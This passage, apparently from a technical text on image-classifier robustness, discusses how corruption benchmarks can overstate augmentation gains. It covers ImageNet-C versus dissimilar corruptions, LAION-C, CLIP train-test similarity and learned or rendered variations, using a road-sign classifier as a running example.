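### Corruptions unlike the standard ones

If much of an augmentation's gain on a standard test comes from its resemblance to the test's corruptions, the gain should shrink on corruptions that resemble the augmentation less. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten whose descriptions differed most from those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one, and finalized the selection before looking at any results for special augmentations.

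The table gives errors in per cent for ResNet-50. The gains are reductions in error compared with the first row.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | New set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Repainted photographs with originals | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in a square) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
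| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (noise learned to mislead the network) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation lost some of its advantage on the new set. Patch Gaussian lost seven-eighths of its gain and AugMix only about two-fifths, even though the two were almost equal on the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C.

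The new set doesn't seem to be harder in general. Among five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, error rose by at most 1.1 points for two and fell by 2.3 to 3.4 points for the other three.

Without two of the ten new corruptions, blue-noise sampling and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian barely improved on default training, with errors of 57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4%. AugMix still had an advantage of about three points.

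The distance measure doesn't cover methods as complicated as repainting, so the decline in that row needs another explanation. The team suggests that repainting mostly helps against fine-grained corruptions, which are rarer in the new set. This would fit the trade-off between fine and coarse detail in the Fourier experiments. The measured distance between blue-noise sampling and impulse noise was also large, although the two are conceptually similar.

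A gain on a benchmark may show only that the training images resembled the test images. Mintun and colleagues therefore propose splitting transformations, like any other data, into separate groups for training, choosing settings and final testing. The road-sign engineers could train on simulated splashes, use simulated scratches to choose the augmentation strength, and keep simulated peeling paint and the photographs of real dirty signs for the final test.

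### Later tests of augmentations

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared augmentation methods on both the standard corruptions and the dissimilar ones. Every method that sometimes produced images close to the originals did better overall than ordinary training. StyleAug, which changes an image's style and produced no such images, gave no improvement. This suggests that an augmentation needs to include mild changes as well as changes that resemble the corruption. It agrees with the earlier finding that repainted photographs improved robustness to corruptions when mixed with ordinary photographs but not when used alone. However, one failed method is weak evidence for a general rule. An engineer could easily test the rule by including some lightly soiled signs.

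Researchers continue to report high scores on the standard corruptions. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on computer-generated images altered by style transfer. They report 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.9% on TinyImageNet-C. All three benchmarks use the standard corruptions, so the scores don't measure how much of the gain would remain on dissimilar ones.

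Their results do show that judging augmentations by eye can be misleading. Style transfer made the generated images less realistic according to a common quality score, but more useful for training. It also worked well with some other augmentations but not all. Engineers should therefore test all the augmentations they plan to use together, since one that helps alone may add nothing to the mixture.

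### Large pretrained models

Engineers may not know which images a large pretrained model has already been trained on. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, and easily found pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar pictures.

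They responded with six artificial distortions that should be rare online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, their test set was about 70 units from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also performed worse on the new distortions, but this is weaker evidence that the distortions were unfamiliar, since a distortion can be harder because it destroys more information.

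Li and colleagues tested whether the distorted pictures were still recognisable by further training a large vision transformer on other photographs with the same distortions. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |

They don't recommend this as a way to make models robust, but the table shows how much a score can rise when training includes the test distortion. The score on clean pictures stays almost the same, so it doesn't reveal that the model was trained on that distortion.

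Familiarity with the distortions doesn't fully explain why large models succeed. On the new distortions, which were probably not in the models' training data, the best of 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier. The images are public, so later models could be trained on them, and the test would then lose its value.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how much CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on similar images in its training data. For each test sketch, they removed every training image that was more similar to it than the closest image in ImageNet, about 8.3 million images in total. When they retrained CLIP from scratch, its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% they would expect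 from an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs.

The close matches therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But many sketches remained in the training data, including sketches of other objects, and CLIP may have learned from them how drawings generally depict things. So the experiment doesn't show how well CLIP would perform on a style absent from its training data.

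In the road-sign test, the versions can still be compared fairly if they are all trained from the same large pretrained model, because they start with the same weights. But if that model has already learned from thousands of photographs of muddy signs, texture augmentation may show no effect even though dirt is a real problem for other models.

### Erased patches and shuffled patches

A test of cue reliance can also resemble an augmentation used in training. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect their results for pretrained networks, citing Cutout and patch shuffling as an example. Cutout's blank squares and the shuffled patches both create straight artificial edges. A network that has learned to ignore these edges through Cutout may do better on shuffled images without having changed how it uses contours.

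Modern training makes a ResNet-50 much better at recognising shuffled images, but a sizeable part of the improvement could come from tolerance of seams. Modern recipes often erase rectangles or replace them with pieces of other images, which exposes the network to seams during training. Pasted seams alone badly hurt the standard network's performance.

Researchers could settle the question with the procedure at the start of this section. They would train three versions of the standard ResNet-50, one without Cutout, one with Cutout, and one with an equally strong colour augmentation. They would then test each on shuffled images, on intact images with the seams pasted on, and under grid distortion, which creates no seams. If Cutout helped on the shuffled images and the pasted seams but not under grid distortion, the higher score would mostly reflect tolerance of straight edges. A gain on all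 three tests would suggest a broader change in the network.

The road-sign engineers could make the same mistake when testing whether their classifier can handle signs partly covered by branches. Training on images with blank squares would help the classifier do well on a test that covers the signs with grey squares, but the good result might not carry over to signs covered by leaves.

### Interpreting the result

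The outcome depends mainly on two measurements, sensitivity to artificial dirt and error on real dirty signs, both compared with the control.

| Sensitivity | Error on real signs | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The augmentation covers the real variation | Keep it, check other variations and individual classes, then work on the next largest source of errors |
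| Falls | Doesn't fall | Artificial dirt is unlike real dirt, or something else about dirty signs causes the errors | Compare the copies with photographs and find out what the misclassified signs share |
| Doesn't fall | Falls | The augmentation helps by another route, or the artificial test is a poor one | Keep it for now and look for the variation that it does affect |
| Doesn't fall | Doesn't fall | The augmentation is too weak or faulty, or the classifier already tolerated dirt | Inspect the altered images and the original sensitivity before trying a stronger version |

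If the classifier becomes less sensitive to artificial dirt but still misclassifies real dirty signs, making the artificial dirt stronger does not usually help, because the classifier has already learned what it can from this augmentation. Real dirty signs may also be old and faded, which could explain the remaining errors. The engineers can check by grouping the errors by attribute, or by photographing the same signs before and after cleaning. If the classifier still fails on the clean signs, dirt was not the cause.

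If errors on real images fall but sensitivity doesn't change, the engineers have improved the classifier but are wrong about why. Perhaps their dirt software also lowers contrast, and many of the dirty signs were photographed in poor light. They could test this by training with the contrast change alone. If that produced the same gain, they could drop the artificial dirt.

If neither measure changes, the first thing to check is how sensitive the classifier was to retextured signs before the augmentation. If it lost only two points on them, it had little to gain, and the engineers could try bent signs instead. If it lost 25 points, the augmentation should have had some effect, and a plausible explanation is that the code has an error or that too few of the training images were altered.

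An augmentation can target the right variation and still make a classifier worse overall if it raises error on other images. Suppose that 10% of the signs on the road are dirty and another 20% are seen in fog. An augmentation that lowers error by 8 percentage points on dirty signs but raises it by 5 points in fog prevents 0.8 errors per hundred signs and adds 1.0, a net increase of 0.2 if error on the remaining signs doesn't change.

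### Learning a variation from photographs

If the artificial dirt is unlike real dirt, the engineers need a better way to make it. Blur and colour shifts have simple formulas, but nobody has a formula for how mud spreads over a sign or how snow changes a street. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) train a generative network to learn such variations from photographs.

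The variation model is a function G(x, δ) that takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ and returns an altered image. For snow, different values of δ might give a light dusting or a blizzard. Training the network G requires two collections of images, one without the variation and one with it. The images need no labels, and the two collections don't have to show the same objects. The network learns to separate the content of a picture from its conditions, so it can combine the content of a clear picture with snowy conditions.

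They then look for classifier weights w that solve

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of loss( G(x, δ), y; w ) ]

The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The inner part finds the conditions that produce the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce it. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so one version of the method, model-based robust training (MRT), tries several random values of δ for each batch of images and trains on the values with the highest loss. Another version uses the gradient to find conditions with higher loss, and a simpler one trains on random conditions without searching for hard ones.

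They tested MRT on the road-sign images of Temel and colleagues, which have severity levels from 0 to 5. They trained the variation model on unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, then trained the classifier on labelled images at level 0 and their altered copies. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on labelled images at levels 0 and 2. The table gives accuracy at level 5, in per cent.

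| Variation | Ordinary training, levels 0 and 2 | MRT |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 74.8 |

MRT did better despite having fewer labels, and it kept its advantage in conditions more severe than any in training. A variation model learned on one collection can also work on another. Robey and colleagues trained a model on the German benchmark to turn bright images dark, then used it to train a classifier on the other road-sign collection. Accuracy on dark signs rose from 47.6% to 73.0%. A team with few evening photographs of its own could use this approach to cover dusk without collecting many more.

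They also chained models to produce two variations at once. On images with both changed contrast and fog, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 23.2%. That is still poor, but neither classifier was trained on images that combined the two.

These experiments leave out part of the controlled test, an equally strong augmentation of an unrelated variation. MRT also makes two changes to ordinary training at once, using a learned variation and searching for hard examples. Running the same search with hand-made snow would show which change matters. The snow and haze in the road-sign images are computer-generated, so the variation model learned to imitate those effects rather than real weather.

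The comparison with AugMix on ImageNet-C is also doubtful. The simpler method with random conditions beat AugMix under four of the five corruptions, the exception being fog, where AugMix scored 29.1% against 24.6%. But AugMix scored only 0.6 to 1.1% under snow, contrast and brightness changes. Guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong when those networks were trained or tested.

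A learned variation can also include unintended changes. If the dirty signs in a collection are mostly old and stand beside country roads, the model may learn to add fading and hedges as well as mud. It may even change a digit on a sign. The engineers should choose clean and dirty photographs from similar places and, as with any other augmentation, have people label a sample of the model's output before using that output for training.

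### Random textures in rendered images

Rendering gives more control than a learned model. The engineers build a three-dimensional sign and use software to vary its surface at random while the geometry, camera and label stay the same. Dirt rendered as part of the surface tilts with the sign and reflects light correctly, unlike a flat overlay on a photograph.

For most objects, texture randomisation can be extreme. A mug covered in zebra stripes is still a mug, and a classifier trained on mugs with hundreds of unrelated surfaces can't rely on any one of them. But a road sign's colours and symbols are part of its meaning, so the software should randomise a layer of mud, scratches or peeling paint on top of the printed face and leave enough of the face visible for people to read.

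Rendering also suits the controlled test, because the engineers can render the same 10,000 scenes with clean signs, with randomly dirty signs, and with clean signs under random colour changes. The three training sets then differ only in the variation under study, whereas two collections of photographs would differ in many other ways.

Rendered signs don't remove the need for real photographs. Classifiers can do badly even on clean rendered objects, as the tests with rendered mugs and bowls showed. Mixing rendered signs with ordinary photographs would reduce this problem. Random patterns may also miss whatever makes real dirt difficult. To check for this, the engineers could render a few of their photographed dirty signs as closely as possible, with the same dirt in the same places, and see whether the classifier makes the same mistakes on the renderings as on the photographs.
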